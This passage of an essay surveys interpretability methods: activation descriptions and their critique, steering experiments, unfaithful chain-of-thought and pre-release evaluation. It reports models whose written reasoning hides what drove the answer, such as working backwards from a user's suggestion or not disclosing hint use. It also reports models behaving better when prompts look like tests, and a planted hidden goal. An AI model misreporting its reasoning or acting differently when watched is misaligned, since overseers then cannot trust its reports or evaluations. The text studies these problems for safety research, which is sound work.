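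The developers report several successes. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly changed language, the descriptions presented an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, an automated auditor used the descriptions to find the cause of a planted hidden goal without seeing the training data, which auditors using sparse autoencoders had not managed to do.

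They also tested a description by editing it. While Claude was writing a poem, the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The developers changed this to "mouse" and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}$$

The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

The developers concede that the descriptions contain invented details. Readers can easily catch false statements about the text, but not about the model's own processing. The developers advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them by another method.

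Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction does not show that a description explains anything. A description can identify an activity while being wrong about what the activity does. For the X-ray network that relies on a tag, a description might read "a metal tag is visible, and the network ignores it". The words about the visible tag could be enough to rebuild the activity, even though the claim that the network ignores the tag is false. Anyone who believed that claim would expect the network to work at a hospital without tags.

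One of the developers' experiments supports this argument. They removed individual claims about the text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims made it worse than removing false ones did, but removing false claims related to the text made it worse than removing unrelated ones. The score seems to reward closeness to the subject, which often goes with truth but isn't the same thing. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. None of these claims concerned the model's own processing, so the experiment doesn't show how often claims about that processing are wrong.

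The argument is convincing about the reconstruction score, but the change from "rabbit" to "mouse" is a test on the model itself. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests and suggest using them routinely. The tester would edit a claim in the description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score does not support the claim. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

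Some claims would remain uncertain even then. One example is a description stating that a model believes it is being tested. The developers found that more realistic prompts changed this measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activity only recorded how artificial a prompt looks. The two explanations lead to different predictions about new inputs. If the activity records only artificial style, the model might respond to a real customer who pastes in a stiffly formatted list of questions as it would in a test. If it reflects a broader judgement about the situation, other clues that the customer is real might prevent this.

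### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always reflect the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64, as described in its written reasoning. When a user asked for a calculation involving cos(23423) and suggested an answer, Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would fit. Changing the suggested answer changed the result of the cosine calculation but not the square root result. Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews broader evidence, including a study in which models that used a hint disclosed it in well under 20% of cases. The written steps seem to affect the answer more on harder problems and in models trained specifically for reasoning. Reading the steps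 can therefore reveal a bad cue, but the absence of a cue from them is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to look automatically for mismatches between the written reasoning and the computation.

### Judging a model before release

Developers test a new model before they release it, but the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Test prompts and real requests are then different distributions, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference in behaviour.

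One check is to find a direction $v$ in the model's activity that distinguishes test-like prompts from ordinary ones, and subtract some of it while the tests run:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\alpha v$$

If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the original results may have been too favourable. The aim is to learn how the model would behave in real use before it is deployed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a complete understanding of models and now prefers methods it can test on tasks with measurable results.

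Steering can mislead because the altered activity may be unlike any that occurs in real use. The subtracted direction might also represent something else, such as general caution. Removing it would then cause harmful behaviour even if the model had never distinguished tests from real requests. Subtracting random directions of the same size is a useful control, but it would not rule out this explanation. Subtracting a direction for caution alone would be a better comparison.

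Outsiders can check only some of these results. Anyone who can prompt the model can test a forecast about its outputs, such as the effect of "@@" on line breaks. But Anthropic has not released the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can't repeat the steering or inspect the features. If a developer reports such an experiment in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, readers have to trust the developer's account of what happened inside the model.

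Outsiders can examine the methods on open models. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode describe how they replicated and extended attribution graphs. Gurnee and colleagues also shared graphs of the line-breaking task for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Outsiders can use these graphs to check whether the method works on those models, but they would need access to Claude's internal activity to check a claim about Claude.
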